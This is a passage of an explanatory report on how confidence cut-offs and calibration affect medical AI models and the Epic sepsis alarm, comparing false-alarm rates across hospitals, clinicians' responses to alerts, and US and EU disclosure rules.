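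A cut-off on confidence therefore works well in the first case and badly in the last. Senoglu and colleagues calculated what would happen if the models gave an answer only when their confidence was at least 6 out of 10. For the hardest questions, they published the number of wrong answers but not the number of right ones. The missing figures in the table are estimates, which assume that the cut-off kept the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, as it would if the confidence scores were no better than chance.

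| Model and questions | Answers offered per 100 questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, familiar | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL, familiar | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| MedGemma, hardest | about 33 | about 8 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL, hardest | about 25 | about 5 | 20 |

On familiar questions, the cut-off raised the share of MedGemma's answers that were right from 81% to 96%, but it also withheld about 10 right answers per 100 questions. On the hardest questions, it cut the number of wrong answers from 76 to 25, but a clinician could trust the remaining answers no more than before, because by this estimate about three-quarters of them were still wrong.

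The researchers also tested a low cut-off of 3 for sending answers to a human reviewer. On the familiar questions, it flagged 10.6% of MedGemma's answers. Of the flagged answers, 91.5% were wrong (reported as "precision"). The flags caught half of all the errors. About 11% of the answers that passed without review were wrong.

Computed confidence can also support a cut-off. MedJev (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible answer in a single pass, without generating text, and converts the scores into probabilities. Its expected calibration error over 36,286 test questions was 6.18 percentage points. It answered 62% of all the questions correctly, and its accuracy rose to 93% on the 14% of questions where it was most confident. A hospital that wanted 93% accuracy from MedJev would have to send the other 86% of cases to a clinician. MedJev answered about 57% of those remaining test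 questions correctly.

About 92% of the test questions were about figures from the biomedical literature, so the calibration error of 6.18 mostly reflects performance on those. Only 4% were about photographs of skin lesions, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate calibration error for them. On these photographs, MedJev recognised 146 of 171 melanomas but also labelled about a quarter of the 909 harmless moles (roughly 227) as melanoma. At least 61% of its melanoma diagnoses were therefore wrong.

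MedJev's training may contribute to this. The developers gave each skin diagnosis equal total weight, however common it was, which helps a model detect rare diseases but tends to push the predicted probabilities of those diseases above their true frequency. If that happened here, the probabilities for melanoma would need correcting before a clinician could use them, and the pooled calibration figure does not show that.

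### A sepsis score at five health systems

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, makes the sepsis alarm. Every 15 minutes, the alarm scores each patient from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen cut-off triggers an alert. Epic released the first version in 2018. An independent validation in 2021 found that it performed poorly, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research that found a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Epic replaced the model in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

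*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

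| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarms per true case, counting visits | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Scores above the cut-off that sepsis followed later in the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |
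| Scores above the cut-off per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version was better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, the first version's PPV was 7% to 14%. The second version still produced three to seven false alarms for each true one, even when each visit counted only once. The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there.

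Wong and colleagues checked calibration with plots and report no summary statistic, but the table shows that the score isn't a calibrated probability of sepsis. If it were, sepsis would follow at least 37% of scores of 37 or more. At Emory, it followed 14%, and the share was also below the cut-off at the other three sites. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, state that a higher score means higher risk but that the score is not an absolute probability. A clinician who sees "37" on a scale from 0 to 100 could easily read it as a 37% chance of sepsis.

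The number of false alarms depends heavily on what researchers count. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital visits, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at the three Tufts hospitals near Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for initial evaluation. When they counted each visit once, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the model's measured ability to separate patients with sepsis from those without fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

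Counting by visit makes the model look better because it discards early false alerts in patients who develop sepsis later. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, which gives the model less time to flag them wrongly. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse or doctor sees on the ward. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's discrimination fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have been correct. The Tufts hospitals used the model without adjusting it to their own patients, and doing so might have improved these results.

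The figures may overstate how much even the true alarms add. Both studies count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders could help to create a confirmed case and make the alarm look more accurate. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility but found that sepsis was no more common after the second version was introduced than before. The second version was also not just detecting treatment that doctors had already begun, because its discrimination was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

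### What clinicians did with the alerts

Clinicians seem to have ignored most of the alerts at one health system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff there acknowledged 13% of alerts from the Epic model in 2023, and attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, many trainee doctors called their sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

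Staff acknowledge an alert by clicking on a screen, so the 13% doesn't measure how often they examined or treated the patient. It also doesn't show whether they responded to the right alerts. If 12 of every 100 alerts were true and staff chose at random which to acknowledge, they would miss about 10 of the 12. If they could recognise the true alerts from the patient's condition, they might miss none, but then they would have learned little from the alarm.

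TREWS, a different sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, had better results. A prospective study at several hospitals linked it to lower mortality and faster antibiotic treatment. The two systems differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them, so the comparison can't show whether better scores explain the better results.

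Neither validation of the second Epic model tested whether seeing a score changes care. In Wong's study, the new alerts replaced the old ones, so there was no period without alerts. At Tufts, the model ran in the background without showing clinicians its output. None of these studies compared live care with and without a displayed score, and the trials that compared advice with and without a confidence score used prepared cases. Since the software can run in the background, as it did at Tufts, a hospital could make the comparison in live care by displaying the scores on some wards and hiding them on others.

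### What the rules require

American and European rules mainly cover what developers must disclose about a tool as a whole. In the United States, a federal certification rule that took effect in 2025 required developers of health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how well the tools had performed in tests. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping that requirement. In the European Union, medical device law requires the instructions for use to state a device's performance characteristics. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, as Boie and colleagues note, and instructions that state the system's accuracy and what could reduce it, but these duties do not yet apply. None of these rules requires developers to show a calibrated probability for each patient, or to tell clinicians what share of alerts is false at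 their own hospital.
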